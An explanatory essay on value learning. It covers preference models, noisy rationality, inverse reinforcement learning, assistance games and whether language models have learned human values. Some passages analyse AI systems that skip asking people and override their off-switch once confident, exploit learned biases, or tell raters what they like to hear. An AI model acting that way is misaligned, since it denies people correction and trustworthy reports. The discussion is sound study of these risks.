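Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that methods for training a system on people's stated preferences must assume a model of how a person's hidden reward function produces the preferences she expresses. They studied whether researchers can get people to express preferences the way the model expects, rather than how to improve the model. If someone's answers change after such an intervention, a learner needs another assumption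 to conclude that only her way of answering has changed, and not what she wants.

### Wanting things that may not exist

Even if the machine overcomes all this and obtains a woman's exact utility function, it may not know what to do, because she values things as her own model of the world describes them. John Wentworth explained this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*, borrowing the name from posts by Abram Demski. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. She wants them to actually be happy, so deceiving her would not satisfy the desire, but no ghosts exist for the machine to help.

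Like ghosts, most of the things people value are *latent variables*, meaning that people infer them instead of observing them directly. For example, people infer trees and other people's happiness from light and sound. Wentworth argued that human utility functions take mostly latent variables as inputs, and that people care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. So if the machine plans with the woman's model, it inherits her errors, but if it plans with a better model, some of the inputs to her utility function may no longer be defined.

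Asking a person to rank possible futures does not avoid the problem. Wentworth imagined a machine that shows someone pictures of different worlds, some of which include a genocide in a remote country. She ranks a world low if she sees a mass grave in a news photograph, but otherwise does not notice the genocide. The machine may infer that she prefers worlds where genocides stay out of the news. Her choices also cannot reveal how much she values the happiness of people she will never affect.

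A learner could fill some of these gaps by inferring some of her values from the rest, as de Font-Reaulx proposed. It could work out that she would object to a catastrophe she has never considered, because the catastrophe would destroy things she is known to value. But it could not use this method to discover that she values distant strangers' happiness for its own sake.

Wentworth thought that the problem can sometimes be solved. "Tree" picks out a pattern that even an alien could discover, because examining one tree helps to predict others. For cases like ghosts, a commenter suggested that the machine could learn how people think one should respond to finding out that something they cared about does not exist, which happens often, instead of imposing a general rule for translating between models. A woman who leaves food out for her grandmother's ghost might stop when she learns the truth,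 or she might continue in her grandmother's memory. Her old utility function does not determine which, because it covered only worlds with ghosts.

A similar problem has arisen in law. Sotala recounts that American landowners traditionally owned the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this would have made every transcontinental flight a series of trespasses. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change was acceptable because landowners lost little that they cared about. A learner that knew the old rule but not the reasons behind it could not have worked out that the change was acceptable.

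### People without a single utility function

Perhaps the search fails because people do not have the thing it is looking for. The people who chose B and C in Allais's lotteries have no utility function for money alone. *Preference reversals* are harder to explain away. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) used pairs of bets like these:

- The *safe* bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
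- The *long shot* has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safe bet and the long shot pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safe bet but demanded a higher price to sell the long shot. In one experiment, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $6. His prices imply that he prefers the long shot to the safe bet. Combined with his choice, this implies that he prefers the safe bet to itself. Choosing seems to draw attention to the odds, and pricing to the prizes. A machine can learn both patterns, but neither is obviously what he really prefers.

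These might just be mistakes, but Wedgwood argued in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that even a perfectly rational person's preferences need not fit a utility function. One meaning of "preference" he considered is *liking*. A rational person can have mixed feelings, and may like a friend's company for his wit and dislike it for his callousness. Another is a *judgement* about which option is better. In that case expected goodness can satisfy the axioms, but the person's beliefs about what is good guide her choices, and utility as a measure of preference becomes redundant. On that view, a machine that learns only her preferences misses what guides her choices.

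Wedgwood considers the view that preference means choice, using an example from Broome in which a person can join the army or the church and neither career is better. The two are not equally good, because adding $500 to the army salary would not make the army better than the church. If she is offered only the army and the church, she regards both as eligible. If she is also offered the better-paid army job, she rules out the original army job but not the church. So whether she prefers the church to the original army job depends on what else is available, and no utility function for careers allows that.

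The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), called such options *on a par*, a relation distinct from being better, worse or equally good. Such hard choices do not come from ignorance, so a machine could not resolve them by learning more about the two careers.

A modest repair replaces the utility function with a set of them. Wedgwood thought the axioms could support no more than this, because they require a ranking of infinitely many options and a finite brain cannot have infinitely many preferences. Suppose every function in the set assigns 10 to the army and 11 to the better-paid army job, but one assigns 9 to the church and another assigns it 12. If an option is eligible whenever it ranks highest on at least one function, then both original careers are eligible when they are the only options, and the original army job drops out when the better-paid one is available.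 Because this matches her choices, Wedgwood's example counts more against defining preferences as choices than against using numbers to describe what she values.

### If people partly construct their values

Slovic and other psychologists came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recall one they already have. Chang has argued in later work that a person who faces a hard choice can gain a new reason for one option by committing to it.

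This changes the third step of Yudkowsky's argument, which assumed that a human utility function exists and that the facts do not specify it. If someone has not yet formed a preference, there is nothing for the facts to specify. The machine may still be able to predict that she will join the army if she visits a barracks first, and the church if she spends a week with a vicar. It would then need a rule for which ways of reaching a decision count as her own, and the predictions do not contain that rule, even if it is short.

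This makes the machine's task easier in some ways. It does not need to know whether the army or the church is right for her, because it can let her decide. Many questions also still have answers. For example, she would be worse off in the lower-paid army job than in the better-paid one, and Anna does not want to be in agony.

But a machine that asks someone what she wants also helps shape her answer. Petersen uses the term "thinkful wishing" for adjusting one's goals to what one can get, as people do when they decide that grapes they cannot reach are probably sour. He warns that a machine that can revise its own utility function may drift towards one that is easy to satisfy. A machine that helps people form their values could likewise ask its questions in whatever way leads them to the wants that are easiest to satisfy.

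## The assumptions that value learners add

Researchers build machines that infer rewards from behaviour, and some work well. The researchers get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by assuming in advance how a person's wants lead to her actions. These assumptions are normative, so no record of her behaviour can confirm them.

### Noisy rationality

The most common assumption is *noisy rationality*, which says that people choose better options more often, but not always. In its standard form, the probability that someone takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is again the value to her of taking that action. The number β measures how reliably she chooses better options. If β is 0, she picks at random, and as β grows, she gets closer to always picking the best option.

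Suppose Anna eats cake on nine evenings out of ten and fruit on the tenth. The formula gives the odds of cake over fruit as exp(β × (value of cake − value of fruit)). These odds are 9 to 1, so if β is 1, she values cake ln 9, or about 2.2, more than fruit. A learner that assumed perfect choice would have to conclude that she is indifferent between them, since otherwise she would never eat the one she values less. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can use how often she chooses each to infer which she values more and by how much.

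Observing more evenings only makes the learner more confident. After ten evenings, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 4.3. After a thousand evenings with the same proportions, it runs from 2.0 to 2.4. If Anna actually prefers fruit and every cake was a lapse, the learner wrongly becomes almost certain that she prefers cake, because the formula assumes that she values more whatever she chooses more often.

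The data determine only the product of β and the difference in value. If β were −1, the same evenings would imply that Anna prefers fruit by 2.2. Assuming that β is positive rules out this flipped explanation. The size of β is only a choice of units if β is the same everywhere, but it may vary. Suppose Anna chooses tea over coffee 19 times out of 20 at the office, where her β is 1, and is tired at home, where it is 0.5. The true differences are 2.9 for tea over coffee and 4.4 for cake over fruit. A learner that used a β of 1 in both places would get 2.9 and 2.2, and would conclude that her preference for tea is stronger.

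### Comparisons between answers

It is often easier to judge a result than to demonstrate it or write a reward function for it. Rawat and Rust mention scrambling an egg, a task for which nobody knows the right reward function. In such cases, a learner can ask people to compare two results. Companies that train chatbots usually interpret such votes with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer i has a score rᵢ, and the probability that someone prefers i to j is

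exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

This is noisy rationality with two options and a β of 1. It identifies the difference in score between any two answers connected by a chain of comparisons. If A beats B by odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1, even if nobody has compared A with C.

Votes can violate this rule, as those from Chatbot Arena did in Xing's analysis. But votes that obey it may still not reflect what people value. Suppose readers have a habit of favouring long answers. If v is an answer's real value and b is the bonus it gets for length, the log odds of preferring i to j are

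(vᵢ + bᵢ) − (vⱼ + bⱼ)

Every answer then has the score v + b, and the model fits perfectly. If answer A is worth 1 more than answer B but B gets a length bonus of 2, readers will choose B 73% of the time, and a chatbot trained on the scores will learn to write long answers.

The model also treats the share of people who prefer an option as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. If 90 people out of 100 slightly prefer a fruit salad to a cake and the other 10 are dangerously allergic to fruit, the vote is 9 to 1 and the salad scores 2.2 higher than the cake. The gap would be the same if all 100 people preferred the salad but one vote in ten was a mistake.

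### Learning the biases too

A learner might include mistakes in its model and estimate them from data. Suppose Anna eats fruit at noon on three days out of four, and the learner assumes that the log odds of cake are

g + t

where g is the value of cake minus the value of fruit, and t is a pull of temptation that she feels only in the evening. At noon the log odds are −ln 3, or −1.1, so g is −1.1 and she prefers fruit. In the evening they are 2.2, so t must be 3.3. This is probably what Anna's friends would say.

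However, the result depends entirely on the assumption that her choices at noon show what she really wants. Perhaps she feels self-conscious about eating cake in front of her colleagues, and only her evening choices show what she likes. Then g is 2.2 and the pressure at lunch is −3.3, and this model fits her meals just as well.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes several earlier attempts to learn biases. Reddy and colleagues (2018) found that learning a person's false beliefs about how the world responds to her actions made the inferred reward more accurate. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn biases of any kind from demonstrations of many similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. One reason is that more tasks do not rule out the flipped explanation, because the same reversal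 works for all of them. A task in which the researchers already know what the person wants, such as a game with a fixed score, would rule it out if she makes the same mistakes in games as elsewhere.

Chan and colleagues (2021) showed that a learner that knows what type of irrationality someone has can sometimes infer her rewards better than it could if she were perfectly rational. This is possible because perfectly rational choices never reveal how much better the best option is than the others.

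But knowledge of people's biases can be dangerous. Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, summarized work with Rebecca Gorman in which they modelled a recommendation system with various amounts of information about its users. They concluded that an AI of any power is more dangerous when it has learned people's irrationalities than when it has learned their values, because it can exploit the irrationalities without giving people anything of value. For example, a shop's machine that has learned that t is 3.3 can exploit this by advertising cake to Anna in the evening. Armstrong and Gorman therefore recommended that AIs learn values directly, instead of learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour.

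### A few labelled examples

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considered whether people could give a machine the missing assumptions as examples. People would label some cases as biases and others as preferences or beliefs, and add a few general statements, such as that people are at least weakly rational and often fail to think of actions they have never seen. The machine would then form its own categories of preference, belief and bias, and apply them to unlabelled behaviour.

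In his optimistic scenario, a few labels are enough because they let the machine learn from psychology papers, novels and encyclopedias, which contain a great deal about what people want. Without labels, the machine could treat these texts as just more behaviour to predict, as one might treat a dishonest politician's speech. Once it has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can start to take the writers at their word and notice when they are lying or exaggerating.

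In the pessimistic scenario, the three categories are too entangled for this. Armstrong argued that anchoring has almost the same formal structure as a taste. A high number makes someone willing to pay more for chocolate, just as hunger does. Anchoring also has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias, so some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble each other. He also noted that the brain reuses its parts, since moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. The machine's categories would then match people's only near the labelled examples. Correcting its errors would extend the match a little further, until the machine reached another area without labels.

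Reading more books would not necessarily help a machine learn what people want. Armstrong quoted a remark attributed to the Greek historian Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To learn about human preferences from it, a reader has to judge whether Herodotus said it, how literally he meant it and whether his experience of war still applies. People make these judgements using an understanding of preferences that the machine still has to learn. A more intelligent machine would have the same difficulty. Even AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, would misclassify images if its labels were wrong or left doubtful cases open.

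A commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. Many biases affect the two differently. For instance, people discount the future more steeply in their actions than in their stated preferences, and may act on racial biases they disapprove of. A learner could treat what approval and action have in common as preference, and the differences as bias. Martin accepted that the learner would still need some information about what counts as a bias, and thought only experiments could show how much less it would need.

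The proposal seems useful, but it adds the assumption that preferences show up equally in approval and action. If Anna disapproves of cake only because her doctor does, the bias is in her approval rather than her actions. The method would also classify a bias as a preference if it affected approval and action in the same way.

### What a wrong assumption costs

No one believes that these models describe people exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in a learner's model are harmless. It analyzes a learner that has unlimited data and finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy if the learner's model were right. An error is harmless by the paper's lenient standard if the same policies are best under this reward function and the true one, and by its strict standard if both rank all possible policies in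 the same order.

| The learner assumes | Harmless errors, lenient standard | Harmless errors, strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None, and it can fail even if people do choose perfectly |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong β, if it is the same in every state |
| Entropy-regularised choice | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

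The result for noisy rationality is encouraging because it only requires that a person's best action be her most frequent one. If Anna wants fruit and eats it on six evenings out of ten, the learner will serve fruit, whatever the reason for the other four. But if she wants fruit and eats cake on nine evenings out of ten, the learner will serve cake.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, which surprised Skalse and Abate because researchers usually choose this number somewhat arbitrarily. For example, suppose Anna gives tomorrow half the weight of today, and is indifferent between a treat today worth 10 to her and a medical check-up tomorrow. The check-up must be worth 20. A learner that assumes a weight of 0.9 will conclude it is worth only 11.1. If the learner also knows that a concert is worth 15 to her, and she has time for only one of the two, it will book the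 concert, even though the check-up is worth more to her. The same problem arises if the learner is wrong about what her actions lead to. Restricting the learner to a plausible class of reward functions generally changes little.

These standards are all or nothing. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct results, but did not analyse that case. Hong and colleagues did study small errors, and measured the error in a model of a person by its *divergence* from her real behaviour. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to the probability the model gave it, averaged over the actions she takes.

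Their first result is that, when actions vary continuously, a model can be as close as one likes to a person's real behaviour and still lead to an error in the reward of more than half the largest possible squared error. Suppose a learner sees someone set a dial to 0.9 once, on a scale from 0 to 1, and infers that she likes high settings. But suppose also that people who like settings near 0 have a compulsion that makes one tiny interval around 0.9 a billion times likelier than it would otherwise be. If the interval is narrow enough, the compulsion hardly affects their overall behaviour, yet a choice inside it is strong evidence that the person likes low settings.

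This example is contrived, since the compulsion has to coincide with the exact setting that the learner saw. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that exclude such cases. They assumed that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make that action attractive again. On this assumption,

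expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where c measures how strongly the logarithm curves. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Improving the model of the person therefore lowers the limit on the error in proportion. However, Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption.

They tested their result on simulated people in three small mazes. Each person could stop at a waypoint for a reward of 1 or go on to a goal worth more, while avoiding lava, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. Some underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. The learner's error about the goal's value grew more slowly than the error in its model of the person.

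In another experiment, ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and a program was trained to imitate their flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Its error fell as its model of the player changed from a nearly perfect pilot to the imitation of the real players. There was no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

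This supports their conclusion that better models of people lead to better inferences. But the researchers chose the position of the pad, so they knew what the players were trying to do and could see where the players went wrong. Nobody can set Anna's values in advance. The error in her case is also large. If she prefers fruit by 2.2, noisy rationality predicts that she will eat cake on one evening in ten, but she eats it on nine. The divergence is 1.76, which is 176 times the value in the example above. A limit proportional to it is too loose to show which food she prefers.

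Their limits for particular biases can also be loose. If a person has two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.8, the limit on the divergence is 20. By comparison, predicting a 50% chance of cake each evening for someone who eats it on nine evenings out of ten gives a divergence of 0.37.

A reward function that is accurate on average can still lead to bad decisions if it overrates a bad option. Suppose a thousand menus are worth between 0 and 10, and a learner scores all of them correctly except one, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 20. If people choose that menu at one dinner in ten thousand, the learner's average error per dinner is 0.002. But a machine that serves the menu with the highest score will serve that one every night. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that some environments amplify small errors in this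 way, which is why they measured errors in the reward function rather than in the decisions based on it.

### Why routes are easier than values

The largest practical success for these methods is the reward function that researchers inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips. According to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the function has 360 million parameters, nearly all of which adjust the reward for individual stretches of road.

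The reported improvements, 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers such as mopeds, are relative increases in the share of trips for which the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The baseline is a system whose penalties engineers had tuned by hand. For cars worldwide, the fastest route matched 39% of trips, the hand-tuned system 43% and the learned system 50%. For two-wheelers in the test cities, the share rose from 45% with the hand-tuned system to 56% with the learned one. Matching half of all car trips exactly is impressive on a network with hundreds of millions of road segments and junctions.

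The choice of normative assumption made some difference. In the test cities, the best version that assumed drivers always take the best route matched 49% of car trips, and the best version of noisy rationality matched 50%. The most accurate method assumed that drivers weigh up all routes noisily for the next ten steps and then plan the best route from there. It beat the most accurate standard method by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so several different accounts of how drivers think predicted their routes almost equally well.

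Besides stable roads, other things make this problem easier than learning values. Drivers type in their destination, which tells the system the most important part of what they want. If a suggestion is bad, the driver loses a few minutes or ignores it. Above all, success means predicting what drivers do, so the system never has to separate their wants from their mistakes. If everyone took one road out of habit but would have been happier on another, a system that recommended the habitual road would score higher than one that recommended the better road. The trips also came from people who were using the app's navigation, and some of them presumably followed its directions.

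A reward function can predict well without describing anyone's values. In an example from Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a convenient road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the system learned a large positive reward for the stretch with the gate, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. This corrected the route, but it doesn't mean that drivers value passing the gate.

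Economists rely more heavily on inferred preferences when they predict the effects of a new policy. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated what would happen under different taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such a prediction is more useful than a match with past trips, but it depends more on the assumptions, because a wrong discount factor could change the forecast without worsening the model's fit to the old data.

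### Machines that ask first

A machine may not need to know what people want if it takes its own uncertainty about this into account. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine both try to maximize the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and learns from what the person does. The original version of the assistance game is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

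Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) used such a game to argue that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) explains their argument with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a machine, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It can book the hotel, do nothing, or ask Alice and obey her answer. Booking gives Alice U, the hotel's value to her, and doing nothing gives her 0. If she approves the booking exactly when U is at least 0, asking gives her whichever of U and 0 is larger. Asking is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if Rob thinks U might be either positive or negative.

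The benefit of asking shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. The table shows the expected value of each option when Rob considers every value of U in a range equally likely. Neth gives the first two cases, and the third follows from the same calculation.

| Range for U | Book | Ask | Benefit of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 to 105 | 55 | 55 | 0 |

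Neth's main objection is that Alice's answers may be misleading. She might lie, deceive herself or be misheard over a bad phone line. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever the value of the hotel. In the second case, asking is then worth 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5, which is 40.5 − 41ε. If ε is more than about 1.2%, this is less than 40, and Rob will book the hotel without asking. If Rob were more confident, an even smaller chance of error would have the same effect.

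Rob might still want to hear Alice's answer. If ε is 2% and Rob could listen and then do as it liked, it would book the hotel whatever she said and expect 40. If it had to obey her, it would expect slightly less. So a learner can want to know what someone prefers without being willing to defer to them.

The case for deference depends on an assumption about human mistakes, just as inferring Anna's wants from her meals does. If Alice follows noisy rationality with a β of 1, she almost never gives the wrong answer when much is at stake, so asking is worth about 40.48 and Rob will ask. In Neth's example, by contrast, her errors are equally likely however much she would love or hate the hotel.

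Neth also questions the proof's assumptions that Rob maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Designers might prefer a machine that pays special attention to the worst outcomes, or one that does not assign precise probabilities when it has little evidence, and such machines sometimes avoid information. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow for the possibility of updating incorrectly.

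Neth accepts that it can be rational for Rob to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable, but points out that assistance games were supposed to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly. If deference depends on the machine's initial probabilities, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably as hard. In a more serious case that Neth adapts from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would approve, it will not ask them.

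A *corrigible* machine would be more dependable than Rob, which submits only while it expects to do better for Alice by submitting. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a corrigible machine as one that checks its plans with people and submits if they want to reprogram or destroy it, because it accepts that its design was probably flawed.

### Deferring about everything else

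A machine could also defer to people about matters other than their values, such as how to weigh very small probabilities. Christiano suggested this in a comment on Yudkowsky's page on reflectively consistent degrees of freedom. He thought it much more promising than having designers find the right settings, because a machine that defers to people about values already needs the techniques for deferring about everything else.

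The reply, probably by Yudkowsky, objected that this only moves the problem into the machine's model of people, and used a puzzle known as *Pascal's mugging* to support the objection. A stranger threatens to harm 10³⁰ people by magic unless someone gives him £5. If the chance that he can do so is one in 10²⁰, the expected number of victims is still ten billion, so an agent that multiplies probabilities by numbers of people will pay, though most people would not. A programmer who has never heard of the puzzle might build a machine that adds up everyone's welfare in this way and see nothing wrong with it during training.

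According to the reply, a machine that learns by predicting human judgements could end up in the same position. "Maximize expected total welfare" is a short rule that fits many of the judgements people make after reflection. Because no case like the mugging came up in training, a learner that prefers simple rules might adopt this one and then pay the mugger.

Part of the disagreement was about which capabilities and safeguards to assume. According to the reply, Christiano seemed to imagine a superintelligence with access to brain scans, and to assume that other safeguards would catch a bad prediction in time. Christiano answered that he was not imagining superintelligences and felt just as good about the approach for existing machine learning systems. He also thought that nobody had given a convincing example of an exotic failure that would affect the kind of system he had in mind, and that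 problems like Pascal's mugging did not seem to arise for it.

Christiano is right that a machine that could defer reliably about values could probably also do so about probabilities. But the reply gives a real reason why deferring reliably is difficult. A machine that was unsure about the mugger could ask someone, whereas one that had settled on the short rule would be confident in its prediction and would not ask, like the machine in Arbital's example that was sure a frozen brain was not a person.

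## What language models trained on human text have learned

A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and companies train the largest ones on a great deal of human writing. Around 2016, Yudkowsky warned against assuming that an AI knows which variables are important just because it keeps getting better at factual questions. Today's chatbots, built from language models, can explain why a cancer patient might mind a drug that flattens her mood but not one that causes a 5% rise in a hormone she has never heard of.

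Whether this refutes Yudkowsky depends on which of three things a model can do:

1. *Predict.* It predicts how people would judge a case.
2. *Select.* It can tell which of the many things it predicts about people a machine ought to pursue.
3. *Act.* It pursues that thing, even when it could do something else.

A skilled con artist accurately predicts his victims' judgements and uses those predictions to rob them. A nurse may know what a patient will ask for today and what he will wish next week he had asked for, and still not know which request to follow.

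### Predicting human verdicts

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, with people on 464 moral scenarios from published studies. The model's ratings of how ethical each action was had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. But because the scenarios had already been published, some of them may have been in the model's training data.

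In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Sarah Schröder and colleagues looked at less familiar cases by making small changes in wording that greatly changed the meaning. A change of this kind would turn "he took her ladder to help her" into "he took her ladder to rob her". The models' ratings then diverged noticeably from people's. This was true even of Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. Different models also gave very different answers to new scenarios.

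Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several chatbots with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The chatbots were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also preferred inaction more strongly than people did when breaking a moral rule would do more good than harm. In a follow-up with 474 people, most of the models leaned towards answering "no" however the question was worded. Such a model may answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague's fraud and when asked whether to keep quiet about it, so its answers don't give a single verdict to compare with a human one.

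Newer models may well do better than the ones in these studies, but a high average score would not show that they have learned what humans value. Suppose a model agrees with people about 9,990 cases out of 10,000, and the other ten all concern frozen brains. A test of ordinary cases would give it a nearly perfect score. Arbital's warning was about gaps like this one, where considerations that made no difference in the training cases decide the answer. The frozen brain is no longer a good test, because the example has been public for about ten years and current models have probably read it, along with the intended answer.

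### Where the answers come from

The training data of language models has included human evaluations from the beginning, because medical case reports, complaints, novels and advice columns record what people care about as well as what happens to them. To predict a patient's letter to her doctor, a model has to learn that she is more likely to mention her mood than her thyroid.

A model trained only on facts about molecules and cells would have had no human evaluations to learn from. Arbital contrasts two kinds of common sense: biological data can teach an AI what a substance does to a body, but not whether people would call it a poison. Language models don't disprove this, because the text they are trained on also includes people's evaluations.

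Yudkowsky's complexity thesis also does not address machines that learn from people. So the third step of his argument is unaffected if the machine has only facts about a world without people.

Language models are evidence against Yudkowsky's bolder suggestion that even a machine with an excellent world model might need a long message to find the boundary of "bad impact". The question "Would most patients mind this side effect?" has 42 characters, or 336 bits at eight bits per character, and a current chatbot given that question can sort side effects fairly well. A rough version of the boundary therefore has low conditional complexity given a model of human text.

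The message is short because the model has already learned much about what the words mean to people. Yudkowsky did not foresee in his 2016 pages that a machine would learn this as a by-product of predicting text, while it was still far from superintelligent.

Yudkowsky also thought people should be suspicious of an AI that seemed to be "pulling correct moral answers from nowhere". He considered it much more likely that such an AI had learned to say whatever would make its programmers trust it than that it had discovered a simple core of morality. There is less reason to suspect this of a language model, because its answers have an obvious source in human text. The suspicion becomes somewhat more reasonable once a company trains the model further on people's ratings, because a model can raise its ratings by telling people what they like to hear.

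Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggested in 2023 a way to test whether a model had worked out an idea or had read it. Developers could train a model only on text written up to 1990, then ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models, trained this way, to come up with anything like extrapolated volition. He admitted that the test was indirect, since having the idea of deferring to people's considered views is different from knowing what those views are.

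### The dispute over Barnett's essay

Soares made this suggestion in an argument over Matthew Barnett's October 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, showed that one part of the alignment problem was easier than MIRI's researchers had claimed.

Barnett distinguished three tasks. An AI may *understand* human values and still be useless to a designer, because it might lie about them or stay silent. *Specifying* values means obtaining an explicit function that people can consult and that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. Getting an AI to *care* means making it maximize that function. Barnett's claim was about specification. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant, so he expected that designers would soon be able to ask one of its successors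 whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate value function. He agreed that MIRI had never expected AIs to lack understanding, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

His evidence that MIRI had expected this to be difficult came from its older writings. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares also considered it critical to design a good process for learning values and to make sure that the machine optimizes the result.

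Barnett also cited Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The man has an "Outcome Pump", a device that makes whatever he specifies more likely. It cannot interpret English, so he sets it to increase the distance between his mother and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

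Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. On his account, the complexity of wishes matters because something equally complicated has to get into an AI's *preferences*, and nobody knows a reliable way to put anything there. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build one but were never the obstacle. In a May 2024 note added to his essay on wishes, he repeated that the essay was about what an AI has to want, not what it could predict.

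Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said that the institute had never considered the kind of explicit value function Barnett described an important part of the problem. He explained the cauldron as a toy problem in the theory of agents. Nobody could write down a formal description of a powerful optimizer that would fill a bucket and then stop, even though the task sounds simple. A real program that fills buckets does not provide this description. Bensinger conceded, in a remark that Barnett quotes, that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

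Barnett objected that his critics were answering a claim about understanding that he had explicitly said he was not making. A year later, he regretted his careless wording and restated the point in terms of behaviour, saying that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended and do not take a literal reading to a disastrous extreme. One later reviewer thought that the essay had raised perhaps the most important question in the field, but that the discussion of it had made essentially no progress.

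The 2016 pages support part of each account. Those about value-laden categories discuss whether an AI would learn the categories as well as whether it would care about them. Arbital warns that people underestimate how hard it is to train an AI to recognize the boundary of "bad impact", and that this concept may be much harder than plain "impact" to convey through examples or communication. Yudkowsky also wrote that complex values may be hard to learn from labelled data, because the data may lack the distinctions needed to reveal every detail. Barnett is right that these passages describe a difficulty in identifying values, and that language models have turned out to be better at identifying them than the passages suggest.

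But the same pages are also about motivation. According to Arbital, a machine can predict exactly what a poison will do and still not object to administering it. The complexity thesis is about how much information an AI's "preferences or utility function" must contain. The essay on wishes concludes that a safe genie must share the wisher's values. So Yudkowsky distinguished predicting from caring before GPT-4 appeared, although his older pages often treat the two difficulties as one.

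Barnett also thought the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn human values, because nobody can write them in by hand. Yudkowsky draws the same practical lesson on his own page. They disagree about how much of the problem remains after the AI has learned those values.

### Choosing between predictions

Suppose a language model could predict everything about a patient who has been offered a cancer drug that flattens her mood.

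| What the model predicts | Its prediction |
|---|---|
| What she will say in the clinic | She will take the drug |
| What she will do at home | She will stop after two weeks |
| What she would decide after meeting former patients | She would take it for six months |
| What most patients in her position say they want | A different drug |

All four predictions may be correct. They correspond to her stated preferences, her behaviour, her considered judgement and the preferences of a group, and human text contains evidence about each. Training a model to predict text does not require it to single out one of them as what she really wants. The model produces whichever fits the context, such as what she would say in the clinic if the text so far looks like clinic notes, or what she did at home if it looks like her diary.

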